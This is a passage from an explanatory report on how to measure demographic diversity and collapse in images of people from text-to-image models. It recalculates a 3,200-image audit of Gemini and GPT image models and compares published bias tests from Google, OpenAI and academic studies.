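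The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, separates the two batches. It extends the effective number of groups to a table of similarities like this one:

1. Divide every number in the table by the number of images, here 4.
2. Find the eigenvalues of the result. These numbers show how much of the batch's content lies along each of several independent directions. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can play the part of group shares.
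3. Calculate the entropy of the eigenvalues, and raise 2 to that power.

The first batch has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which give an entropy of 1 bit and a Vendi score of 2. The second has one eigenvalue of 0.5 and three of 0.167, which give an entropy of 1.79 bits and a Vendi score of 3.5. If a tester sets the similarity to 1 for people in the same group and 0 for people in different groups, the Vendi score equals the effective number of groups.

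Evidence from text also favours the Vendi score over average distance. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on simulated data and Wikipedia sentences, but not on images of people. They varied the number of categories in a collection, how evenly it covered them, or how different they were, and checked whether each score moved in the right direction. The Vendi score did better than average distance on all three, and they advise against using average distance at all. Another measure, graph entropy, did best overall. No measure responded to only one kind of change, so a higher Vendi score doesn't show which kind occurred.

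*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) compared the Vendi score with people's judgements of which of two image sets was more diverse. With the best embedding, the score matched their judgements about 65% of the time, or 80% when the two models were more clearly different. The images showed food, nature and objects, so these figures may not hold for images of people.

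Diversity is hard to score partly because "diverse" is vague. In a pilot with sets of four images, people gave the expected answer in 30% of comparisons when the question did not name an attribute, and in 82.5% when it did. A set of apples can vary in colour or in background, and a general embedding mixes the two.

A Vendi score can miss demographic collapse. Friedman and Dieng show that when groups have nothing in common, the score for the whole batch is the effective number of groups multiplied by the geometric mean of the groups' own scores, weighted by each group's share of the batch. Suppose one model draws only White people, who are varied enough to score 6. Another model draws five racial groups equally, but the people within each group are so alike that each group scores 1.2. The second batch also scores 5 × 1.2 = 6. Real groups overlap, so the formula would not hold exactly, but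 greater variety within one group could still offset the absence of others.

The usual bootstrap for estimating uncertainty draws some images more than once, and a repeated image lowers the Vendi score. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), which used a version of the score on 73 website designs, avoided the bootstrap for this reason. One of its alternatives was to draw 66 designs at a time without repeats. For images of generated people, a tester can draw subsets of prompts in the same way, using the same number of images for each model being compared.

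### Separating faces from backgrounds

A batch of four images might show the same man in an office, on a beach, in a forest and in a kitchen. If the similarity of two whole images is the average of their face similarity and their background similarity, every pair scores 0.5, because the faces are identical (1) and the backgrounds have nothing in common (0). The Vendi score is then 2.9 out of a possible 4 for the whole images, but 1 for the faces alone.

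Four completely different people in front of the same grey wall would also have a similarity of 0.5 for every pair, so their whole-image score would be 2.9, but their face-only score would be 4. Real embeddings don't combine faces and backgrounds so simply, but they can hide repeated people in the same way.

*ACVA-Bench* (2026), which tests images of abstract concepts, uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for images that differ on the surface but share the same central idea. The choice of crop can change a diversity score even when the content is fixed. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, the Vendi score for the same websites ranged from 12.0 for full pages to 16.3 for the shallowest crop.

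For a face-only score, software crops each face from the image and passes it to a network trained to recognise individuals. Borse and colleagues used this method to compare Google's Gemini image model with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Gemini produced 43% as many distinct faces as the number of people requested, and GPT-Image-1 produced 90%, although their image quality scores were similar (31.9 and 33.4).

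Mucher and colleagues measured both whole-image and face similarity. Their prompts asked for an ID-style photo with a neutral expression and a clean background, which removed much of the variation that could hide a resemblance between people. The average whole-image similarity was 0.614 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 0.592 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.500 for Flux Schnell. Two Stable Diffusion faces, one for "a person from Oakland" and one for "a person from Queens", had a similarity of 0.838.

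They also calculated a homogeneity gap for each group, which is the average similarity between its members minus their average similarity to people outside the group. The gap for Black people's faces was widest in Flux Schnell, at 0.110, although that model had the most varied faces overall.

For Asian people, the gap was larger for whole images than for faces alone (0.088 versus 0.065 in Stable Diffusion, and 0.106 versus 0.083 in Imagen). Mucher and colleagues take this as a sign that the images were alike in style more than in facial features. In Stable Diffusion, the gap for faces was larger for White people (0.107) than for Asian people, so the problem does not affect only minorities.

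Grouping the faces by skin tone produced the largest differences in average face similarity. In Imagen, the average was 0.405 for the 40 faces with the darkest skin and 0.183 for the next-darkest group. In Flux Schnell, it fell from 0.342 for the darkest skin to 0.251 for the lightest.

These gaps are evidence of homogenisation within groups, not of collapse. A fully collapsed batch contains only one group, so it has no gap to measure. Part of the gap may also come from the embedding, as with CLIP's scores for real photographs. Face-only scores complement group counts but cannot replace them, because a batch of very different White men would score well.

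### Which scores to report

Four scores cover most of what a reader needs: the largest-group share, the effective number of groups, the homogeneous-prompt rate and the joint entropy. A tester can use them in this order:

1. **Publish the counts for each prompt.** Anyone can then recalculate every label-based score, including for a smaller batch. State the labeller, the categories and the number of images per prompt.
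2. **Find the largest group on each attribute.** Give its name and share, with an interval, for all images together and for each prompt that asks only for a person. If one group has nearly all the images across the whole range of prompts, the result points to demographic collapse.
3. **Compare the pooled result with the individual prompts.** Give the effective number for all images and the average entropy within prompts. If the pooled batch is mixed but most prompts are not, the result points to prompt-level collapse. The homogeneous-prompt rate, always with *n* beside it, shows how many prompts had no exceptions.
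4. **Check combinations.** If the single attributes look balanced, compare the joint entropy with the sum of the separate ones, and list the combinations that never appeared.
5. **Add a face-only score if the people look alike.** Report a whole-image score separately, if at all.

Distance from a reference belongs in the report only when the tester has a reason for choosing that reference and gives the reason.

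There is no agreed threshold for "nearly all", so the tester should choose one before looking at the results and then show whether a slightly different threshold would change the verdict. The invented batch, at 88% White, would count as collapsed with a threshold of 85% but not with one of 90%. The tester should therefore report the counts before the verdict: "The classifier labelled 88 of 100 people White and none Indian. Two of the five prompts produced only White people in 20 images each."

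A fair verdict for that batch would be "a strong default to White people, with possible prompt-level collapse on two prompts". We say "possible" because the Wilson interval for 20 White people out of 20 goes down to 84%. Finding no Indian people in 100 images also doesn't show that the model does not draw Indian people, particularly when no prompt has asked for one.

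## A worked audit of 3,200 images of "a person"

Balestri's February 2026 audit shows how the steps so far fit together, because its prompts specified almost nothing about the person and its tables are detailed enough to recalculate the scores. It compared two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image ("Gemini" here, also nicknamed Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 ("GPT").

### Prompts, settings and labels

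Balestri used the wordings "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model made 400 images per wording, or 1,600 in total. With 400 images, a group that makes up 1% of a model's output for a wording has a 98% chance of appearing at least once.

Balestri requested the images through the companies' APIs with default settings, except for a fixed resolution, set no seeds and discarded no images. The face detector found a face in all 3,200 images. If an image showed several people, only the largest face counted.

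DeepFace then gave each face a gender, a race and an age. A separate program measured skin tone in five steps:

1. It evened out the contrast between light and dark areas, then blended the result equally with the original image to avoid exaggerating the skin's texture.
2. It treated the brightest pixels in the background as white and shifted the colours of the whole image to match. Ordinary white balance assumes that an image averages out to grey, which would distort the skin colour in a close-up of a face.
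3. It located 468 points on the face and used them to select the skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
4. It sorted the skin pixels into four clusters by colour and averaged the largest clusters, using enough of them to cover at least 36% of the skin. This reduces the effect of shadows and shiny patches.
5. It matched the average colour to the nearest tone on the Monk scale, the Fitzpatrick scale and PERLA, a scale on which higher numbers mean lighter skin.

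Balestri names two different formulas for finding the nearest tone: a simple distance between colours, and CIEDE2000, which adjusts that distance to better match human vision. The choice of formula could move a borderline face into the next category.

### Race

| DeepFace label | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) |
| Latino/Hispanic | 42 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 23 | 0 |
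| Black | 0 | 38 |
| Asian | 0 | 6 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of groups | 1.22 | 1.18 |

The entropies and effective numbers here are new calculations from the counts Balestri published. Both models scored about 1.2 effective groups out of a possible five. The Wilson interval for the White share is 94.9% to 96.8% for Gemini and 95.9% to 97.6% for GPT, so sampling error cannot explain the result.

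None of Gemini's 1,600 faces received a Black or Asian label. By the rule of three, each label's true rate for this mix of wordings is probably below 0.2%. For any one wording, with 400 images, the limit is about 0.75%.

The two models' racial distributions differ by more than chance would explain (Balestri reports *p* < 0.001). But the difference is small, since changing only 59 of one model's 1,600 labels would make its distribution match the other's. The models differ mainly in which people appear as the rare exceptions.

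The race table combines all four wordings. Balestri describes the pattern as stable across them but doesn't give counts for each one. Even if all 50 of GPT's non-White faces came from one wording, 87.5% of the faces for that wording would still be White.

### Gender

The models had opposite defaults on gender. Overall, women made up 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images and 29.4% of those in GPT's. The entropies below are also new calculations, made from the image counts behind each percentage.

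| Wording | Women, Gemini | Entropy (bits) | Women, GPT | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.57 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 0.08 | 36.2% | 0.94 |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 0.48 | 8.0% | 0.40 |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 0.05 | 72.5% | 0.85 |
| All images together | 93.7% | 0.34 | 29.4% | 0.87 |
| Average within wordings | | 0.29 | | 0.56 |
| Between wordings | | 0.05 | | 0.31 |

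GPT's pooled entropy is fairly high at 0.87 bits, but 0.31 bits of that come from differences between the wordings. GPT drew women in 3 of 400 images for "a human being" (Wilson interval 0.3% to 2.2%) and in 290 of 400 for "someone" (68% to 77%). Differences between the wordings added only 0.05 bits to Gemini's pooled entropy.

No wording produced only one gender, so the homogeneous-prompt rate is zero for both models. But if a tester drew 20 of GPT's 400 images for "a human being" at random, there would be an 86% chance that all 20 showed men.

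### Age

DeepFace estimated an average age of 26.5 for the people in Gemini's images and 31.7 for those in GPT's. Balestri says that children and elderly people were rare but gives no counts by age group, so the tables aren't enough to calculate an entropy for age.

They do allow an estimate of the spread. Balestri's *t*-test compares the two averages and gives a *t* of 42.35, ignoring the sign. This value is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, so the typical standard deviation within a model is

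5.2 / (42.35 × √(2/1,600)) ≈ 3.5 years

With a spread that small, most of the estimated ages lie within seven years of the model's average.

### The verdict

The table applies two possible thresholds for "near-total" to the largest group's share.

| | 90% threshold | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, race | Collapse | Collapse, but the interval extends just below 95% |
| GPT, race | Collapse | Collapse |
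| Gemini, gender | Collapse over all images | Collapse only for "a person" and "someone" |
| GPT, gender | Collapse only for "a human being" and "an individual" | Collapse only for "a human being" |

On these labels, both models collapsed onto White people. Gemini also collapsed onto women, though less completely, and GPT collapsed onto men, but only for some prompt wordings. Age looks very concentrated in both models, but we would need counts by age group to tell whether it collapsed.

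The tables report race and gender separately, but they still limit how the two can combine. Even if all 101 of Gemini's men were White, 1,434 of its 1,600 images, or 90%, would show White women. The joint entropy also cannot exceed the sum of the separate entropies, so Gemini drew at most 1.5 effective combinations of race and gender out of a possible ten, and GPT at most 2.2.

### Skin tones that do not match the race labels

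People in Gemini's images had darker measured skin than those in GPT's for all four wordings, although DeepFace labelled nearly everyone from both models White. The largest gap was for "a person", where the average Monk tone was 5.14 for Gemini and 3.52 for GPT.

Gemini's skin tones also varied more on the PERLA and Fitzpatrick scales, but on the Monk scale GPT had the larger standard deviation for three of the four wordings. For "a person", Gemini's standard deviation was only 0.61 Monk steps, and 99% of the people it drew were women. It may have drawn nearly the same woman repeatedly, and a face-only similarity score could show whether it did.

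The Fitzpatrick percentages correspond to these numbers of images with skin of Type IV or darker:

| Wording | Gemini, out of 400 | GPT, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 31 | 0 |
| "a person" | 72 | 1 |
| "an individual" | 98 | 3 |
| "someone" | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 245 | 4 |

DeepFace labeled only 65 of Gemini's faces as something other than White, so at least 180 of the 245 people with darker measured skin had a White label.

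One possible reason is makeup. Balestri saw in the images that the women often had blush or warm-toned makeup on their cheeks, which the skin measurement includes. That might explain some of Gemini's darker tones, since nearly all its people were women. But GPT's averages do not follow the same pattern across wordings. Its lightest average was for "someone", which produced mostly women, and its darkest for "an individual", which produced 92% men.

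The other possibility is that DeepFace labelled some brown-skinned people White. If all 245 people with darker skin were non-White, Gemini's White share would be 85% at most, and the race result would no longer meet the 90% threshold. This is an extreme case, since White people can also have tanned skin or appear in warm light.

GPT's results have the opposite problem. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's people Black, but only four of GPT's images had skin of Type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the 38 had lighter measured skin than that. Some Black people have light skin, but 34 out of 38 is suspiciously many. Either DeepFace applied the label wrongly, which would mean GPT drew even fewer Black people than the table shows, or the colour correction made dark skin too light, which would mean the skin-tone results exaggerate how pale GPT's people are.

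A hand check could settle much of this without any new images, because Balestri published all 3,200 along with the code. Annotators could review these groups:

- all 115 faces with a label other than White
- every White-labelled face with skin of Type IV or darker
- a random 300 of the remaining faces from each model

That comes to fewer than 1,000 images. If none of the 300 random faces from a model looked non-White, the rule of three would put the non-White share of its remaining faces below about 1%. The annotators could also judge skin tone, which would help show whether the colour correction or the makeup had distorted the measurements.

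### How far to trust DeepFace

The race, gender and age results depend on DeepFace, and Balestri reports no comparison of DeepFace's labels with human labels. Wei and colleagues tested DeepFace on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts specified the person's attributes. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the prompt.

| | DeepFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Race, five categories | 75.8% | 78.9% |
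| Gender | 81.3% | 99.2% |
| Age, five groups | 37.3% | 70.7% |

**Race.** DeepFace may label too many people White. Yamani and Baslyman (2024), in *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework*, compared its labels with human annotations on 1,110 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace often confused Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces with one another or labelled them White.

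This bias would have to be very strong to change the conclusion. For Gemini's true White share to be 80%, DeepFace would have to label about four in five non-White people White, even if it never made the opposite mistake. Nor does DeepFace label generated faces White by default, since it labelled only 59.1% of 8,000 Stable Diffusion images White in *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

Labelling errors can also make a batch look more diverse than it is. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports a classifier test in which DeepFace gave 7.5% of faces a label outside the study's categories, such as Latino or Middle Eastern. All the non-White labels on Gemini's images were Latino or Middle Eastern, and they made up 4.1% of its images. Labelling errors could therefore account for all of them, in which case Gemini drew only White people.

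DeepFace's documentation lists a sixth race category, Indian, which is missing from Balestri's table. The five published rows add up to 1,600 for each model, so DeepFace labelled none of the faces Indian. Counting the empty category lowers the normalised entropies to 0.11 for Gemini and 0.09 for GPT.

**Gender.** DeepFace tends to mistake women for men, so Gemini's 93.7% women is more likely to be too low than too high. GPT's results are less certain. Doh and colleagues found that DeepFace recognised only 76.5% of the women in Stable Diffusion 3.5's images. If the same rate held for GPT's images, and DeepFace never mistook a man for a woman, the true share of women for "a person" would be about 47% instead of 36%. For "an individual", the share of men would drop from 92% to just under 90%, which would change the verdict at the lower threshold. "A human being" would still produce about 99%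 men.

That rate comes from another model's images. A better test would run FairFace on Balestri's images and have people label a few hundred from each model, especially images from the three GPT wordings that produced a noticeable number of women.

**Age** is DeepFace's weakest attribute. Yamani and Baslyman found that its age estimates were lower and less spread out than human estimates, especially for men. The narrow range of ages in Balestri's audit may therefore come partly from the classifier. The real age gap between the models could also be larger than 5.2 years, since GPT drew more men. Human labels for broad age groups would show whether older people were missing or DeepFace underestimated their ages.

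### What new images would have to test

The limitations Balestri lists include reliance on software labels and the effect of makeup and lighting on measured skin tone. Balestri also never prompted the models for diversity, and the results apply only to the model versions tested.

Another limit is that GPT's overall share of women depends heavily on which prompt wordings are included. Without "someone", it would fall from 29.4% to 15%. If the four wordings were a random sample of ways to ask for a person, the standard error of GPT's average would be about 16 percentage points, so a repeat of the audit would need more wordings.

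All four prompts were in English, so the audit cannot show whether either model has a different default in another language. The word "photorealistic" could also affect the results, perhaps by making the images resemble stock photography. To check this, a tester could generate another 400 images per wording without the word and compare them with images from prompts that say "a photo of" instead.

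The audit also used only prompts for a person, with no other details, so its conclusion about race can't be generalised to the models' overall behaviour without testing prompts about jobs and everyday scenes.

Both models also have successors, Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* tested GPT Image 2 on software tasks. For tasks such as debugging and individual programming, more than 95% of the images of one person showed someone with light skin. That suggests the model still defaults to light skin, but the prompts were too different for a direct comparison. Rerunning Balestri's four prompts on the newer versions would show how much has changed.

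A 2026 undergraduate thesis by Gauri Sood, described in Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias*, gives some independent support for the results on the older models. When Sood asked for "a realistic image of a human", GPT-Image-1, an earlier OpenAI model than the one Balestri tested, usually drew a young White man, and Nano Banana usually drew a young White woman. GPT-Image-1's default persisted when Sood tried synonyms for "human" and different sentence structures. The article gives no percentages, so it supports the direction of Balestri's results but not their size.

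## What other tests have found

Developers and outside researchers have counted the people in many other batches of generated images. They used different prompts, labels and batch sizes, so the most reliable comparisons are between models in the same test. Google and OpenAI have each published a test comparing two generations of its own models.

### Google's tests of Imagen 2 and Imagen 3

While developing *Imagen 3*, Google tested it and its predecessor with what it calls "generic people-seeking prompts". Classifiers sorted the people in the images by age (under or over 30), skin tone (four bands of the Monk scale) and perceived gender.

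| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 67.3% | 62.5% |
| Monk tones 1–3 (lightest) | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Monk tones 4–6 | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| Monk tones 7–8 | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Monk tones 9–10 (darkest) | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Under 30 | 55.6% | 58.2% |
| Prompts with one gender | 50.00% | 15.48% |
| Prompts with one skin-tone band | 25.89% | 19.66% |
| Prompts with one age band | 36.16% | 25.94% |

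The share of prompts that produced people of only one gender changed the most. A third of the people Imagen 2 drew were feminine, but half of its prompts produced only one gender. Google says it counts such prompts because a list with equal numbers of stereotypically masculine and feminine prompts can make a biased model look fair.

Google does not say how many images it made per prompt, so it is hard to tell how serious the 50% rate was. With four images per prompt, a model would reach that rate if it drew men 84% of the time for every prompt. With 100 images, it would have to draw men 99.3% of the time.

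A separate Google team made 100 images for each of 140 professions, or 14,000 per model.

| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monk tones 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Monk tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Monk tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Monk tones 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Feminine, where gender was clear | 30% | 36% |
| Under 35, among feminine people | 94% | 86% |
| Under 35, among masculine people | 64% | 60% |

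Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 both drew men of various ages, but the women they drew were mostly young. In Imagen 2's images, 94% of the women looked young, so older women were nearly absent. The darkest skin tones were still almost absent from Imagen 3, appearing in roughly 40 of 14,000 images. The test used 100 images per profession, enough to measure prompt-level collapse well, but Google published only shares pooled across professions.

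### OpenAI's test of DALL·E 3 and 4o image generation

In March 2025, OpenAI compared DALL·E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation. The test used prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and prompts for groups, such as three construction workers, with 20 images per prompt. Entropy in this test runs from 0 to 1.

| | DALL·E 3, one person | 4o, one person | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
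|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% | 80% | 100% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% | 89% | 100% |
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
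| Prompts with more than one gender | 35% | 46% | 95% | 100% |

DALL·E 3's results for one person are strong evidence of a collapse onto White people, because the prompts named a range of traits and jobs. Its successor, 4o, was much more varied. Out of seven racial groups, the published shares give an effective number of 1.5 for DALL·E 3 and 2.8 for 4o. Most of the gain came from drawing more Black people. East Asian people became rarer, and the share of Southeast Asian people rounded to 0% for both models.

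Gender variety improved less. For 54% of the one-person prompts, 4o drew the same gender in all 20 images. Its pooled gender entropy, calculated from the 79% male share, is about 0.74 bits, while the average within prompts was 0.27 bits. If OpenAI gave every prompt equal weight, differences between prompts accounted for nearly two thirds of the variety in gender, compared with about one third for race. The gender 4o drew therefore depended heavily on the prompt, which is the pattern that stereotyping produces.

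Both models' results on gender looked far better with group prompts, possibly in part because an image of three people has more chances to include an exception.

### Newer commercial models

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would use entropy and the rate of mixed prompts as key measures of progress on gender. Its next two system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, contain no demographic results. These are the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September. Both concentrate on whether safeguards block prohibited images, such as sexual or violent ones, and on whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. The cards therefore don't show whether the gains of 2025 lasted, though the omission isn't evidence that the newer models are worse.

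*IMPLICIT-Bench* used prompts that did not ask for a stereotype and scored how strongly the images matched one, from 0 to 5. GPT Image 2 scored 3.49, Qwen-Image 3.39, Stable Diffusion 3 3.22 and Google's Nano Banana 2 3.16. GPT Image 2 also followed prompts most accurately, with 99.6% of its images matching them, so better prompt-following did not bring weaker stereotypes. A stereotype score cannot show whether a model draws nearly the same kind of person for every prompt.

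Mucher and colleagues found that Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell did. On prompts that used surnames or places, it also had the largest disparity for Black people relative to population data. Many of the places, jobs and surnames in the prompts hint at race, so the result does not separate the model's default from its response to those hints.

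### An early baseline from 2023

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tested the prompt "person" on OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and on Stable Diffusion v1. They kept the first 50 images of people from each model, and three crowdworkers labelled each image.

DALL·E 2 drew 70% men, while Stable Diffusion drew 66% women. At least 70% of the people from each model were White. DALL·E 2 drew nobody who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, and Stable Diffusion drew nobody who looked Latino or Middle Eastern.

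Neither DALL·E 2 nor Stable Diffusion had collapsed on gender. The samples were small, so the Wilson interval for DALL·E 2's male share runs from 56% to 81%, and a group that never appeared in the sample could still make up about 6% of a model's output. The prompts also differed slightly, because DALL·E 2 gave better results with "a portrait of" and Stable Diffusion with "a photo of".

More specific prompts often produced a collapse. DALL·E 2 drew only men for traits such as "intelligent", "rational" and "energetic", and almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers. It drew no Black people for 72% of the occupations tested, compared with 37% for Stable Diffusion.

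However, both models under-represented White people among childcare workers and housekeepers by more than 50% compared with US labour statistics. Specifying one attribute could also reduce the variety in another. DALL·E 2 drew mostly men for "a portrait of an announcer", but when Naik and Nushi added "female", most of the women looked East Asian.

### Eight models with the same neutral prompt

Wei and colleagues gave all eight models the same request for a front-facing portrait of a person, so their study allows a wider comparison. The last column shows how many of 24 combinations of gender, race and age each made up at least 1% of a model's 1,000 faces.

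| Model | Women | Black | Under 40 | Combinations at 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-Schnell | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% | 13 |
| Proteus V0.3 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% | 7 |
| SANA 1.5 | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 4 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 6 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% | 11 |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% | 6 |
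| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% | 9 |

SANA and Proteus produced the most demographically concentrated faces. Over 60% of SANA's faces were White women whom the classifier labeled as aged 10 to 19. The age is less certain than the gender because Wei and colleagues found that generated teenagers and young adults often looked the same. None of SANA's 1,000 faces was over 40.

Of the people Proteus drew, 97% were men, nearly all of them White. Its racial distribution was 0.81 away from that of the world population, which Wei and colleagues estimate to be about 11% White. If Proteus overrepresented only White people, they made up about 92% of the people it drew.

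About 90% of the faces Hunyuan-DiT generates are Asian, which is close to the share of Han Chinese in China's population, about 91%. Wei and colleagues take this match as evidence that a developer can fit a model to its intended users. The argument works only for race, because 82% of the model's faces are women, a higher share than in any country's population.

Wan2.1, from Alibaba, came closest to balance on gender and race together. Young Black women made up 6.4% of its faces, compared with the 5.3% expected from the world population if age, gender and race were unrelated. Switching to a Chinese prompt left its gender split broadly unchanged, whereas the share of women in Kolors's images fell from nearly half to almost none.

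Even Wan2.1's output was skewed by age, which an audit limited to gender and race would have missed. Six of the eight models drew people under 40 more than 90% of the time, compared with 63% of the world population. Only eight of all 8,000 faces were of women over 60, and seven of those came from Kolors.

Averages over several models can also hide collapse. Across the four Western models, 26.5% of the faces were young White men and 26.2% were young White women, but much of this balance comes from Proteus drawing almost only men and SANA drawing almost only women. The Western and Chinese averages were also similar, even though the models within each set differed greatly. Where a model was developed is therefore a poor predictor of whom it draws.

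### Defaults that changed with one word

Wei and colleagues then added one of six emotions to the prompt and generated 1,000 faces per model for each emotion. The figures below pool all eight models.

| Prompt | Men | White | Black | Asian | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | 57.6% | 49.0% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
| Happy | 57.7% | 42.7% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| Sad | 73.9% | 72.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
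| Surprised | 79.5% | 83.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Fearful | 73.3% | 81.8% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Disgusted | 90.8% | 81.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Angry | 95.4% | 63.1% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

The word "angry" caused a gender collapse in several models. In four of them, fewer than 10 of the 1,000 angry faces were women.

The totals also limit how far individual models' neutral defaults could have carried over to angry faces. The eight models together drew about 366 angry women. Even if SANA had drawn all of them, women would make up only 37% of its angry faces, compared with 95% of its neutral ones. Similarly, the 197 angry Asian faces could make up at most 20% of Hunyuan-DiT's angry faces, compared with about 90% of its neutral ones.

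For one neutral prompt, SANA almost always produced women and Hunyuan-DiT almost always produced Asian people, but adding a single word to the prompt ended these defaults. Neither model had therefore collapsed onto that group across all prompts. Older people were more consistently scarce. People over 60 made up at most 5.5% of the faces for any emotion, and about 1,000 of the study's 56,000 faces overall.

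### Emergency scenes

*EmergencyBias* (August 2026) tested seven models on six emergencies, including a house fire, a car accident and a person struggling in a river. Each prompt described an emergency and how a "nearby person" reacted. The researchers labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander separately.

When the prompts didn't specify appearance, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the bystanders were men. People with dark skin made up less than 7% of each group, but the most common skin tones were medium, not light.

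For each attribute, the study measured how far the shares *p*ᵢ of *n* groups were from equal:

DBS = (1/*n*) × Σ |*p*ᵢ − 1/*n*|

With two genders, this score is the larger gender's share minus 50 percentage points. Adding 50 points gives that share, averaged over the two roles.

| Model | Gender score | Share of the larger gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 9.32 | 59% |
| Seedream 5 | 20.00 | 70% |
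| GPT Image 1.5 | 28.33 | 78% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 28.95 | 79% |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 30.00 | 80% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 44.64 | 95% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 44.74 | 95% |

The paper does not report which gender was more common for each model, though the pooled results suggest it was usually men. FLUX.1 dev and Qwen-Image-2512 were also concentrated on age, with about 90% of people in a single age group out of three. The researchers ran these two models on their own hardware and the other five through APIs, where extra software may alter the prompt.

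The emergencies explain part of the skew. The pooled gender score was 27.3 in emergencies and 15.5 in matching scenes where nothing was wrong. This means the more common gender made up about 77% in emergencies and 65% in ordinary scenes. A model that looks collapsed in emergency scenes might therefore draw a more even mix in other scenes.

The evidence for individual models is also limited. The study used 60 emergency prompts, ten for each emergency, and made ten images per prompt. If one prompt per emergency did not specify appearance, each model's score comes from only 60 images. Three vision-language models labeled the images by majority vote. The published check of these labels against human annotators covers actions such as posture and helping, but not gender, age or skin tone.

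### Default countries

Default settings can be narrow as well. Seo, Ismaila and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Blindspots*, asked five open models for 36 kinds of subject, such as a house, a main dish or a chef. They named one of six countries in some prompts and no country in others. They compared the results in three steps:

1. CLIP converted each image into an embedding, and a clustering program sorted each model's embeddings into groups of similar images.
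2. For each country, the researchers calculated what share of its images fell into each cluster.
3. They scored how similar two countries' shares were, with 1 meaning identical. The score is the harmonic mean of the cosine similarity and 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

Images from prompts that named no country were most similar to those for the United States, with an average similarity score of 0.892 (95% interval 0.844 to 0.931). By comparison, the score between China and Korea was 0.888, and between Kenya and Nigeria 0.864. The intervals overlap, so the test does not establish that the images with no country named are closer to those for the United States than China's are to Korea's. India's images were also often close to those with no country named. In all five models, both the United States images and those with no country named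 looked more modern than traditional.

Naik and Nushi had earlier found a similar pattern in everyday scenes such as weddings and offices. Images from prompts that named no country were closest to those for the United States, Australia and Germany, while those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea were among the farthest away. The two studies used different models and measures, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. Neither result measures the share of any group of people, however, because many of the images show food, buildings or landscapes.

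Seo and colleagues counted people in a smaller test of 12 occupations, with ten images per occupation from each model. Chief executives and police officers were mostly men, nurses and librarians were mostly women, and teachers were close to even. Light skin dominated in most occupations. Gender therefore followed job stereotypes, while light skin looked more like a general default. However, ten images are too few to show a collapse for any one model and job.

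### Sorting the cases

The table sorts these results using a 90% threshold for "near-total". "Across prompts" means the concentration held for all the open prompts in a test, which may be a narrow set.

| Verdict | Model and group | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse across prompts | DALL·E 3: White people | Traits and jobs, one person | OpenAI |
| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5: White people | Four wordings of "a person" | Balestri |
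| Prompt-level collapse | DALL·E 2: men | Traits such as "intelligent" | Naik and Nushi |
| | SANA 1.5: women | One neutral prompt | Wei and colleagues |
| | Proteus: White people and men | One neutral prompt | Wei and colleagues |
| | Hunyuan-DiT: Asian people | One neutral prompt | Wei and colleagues |
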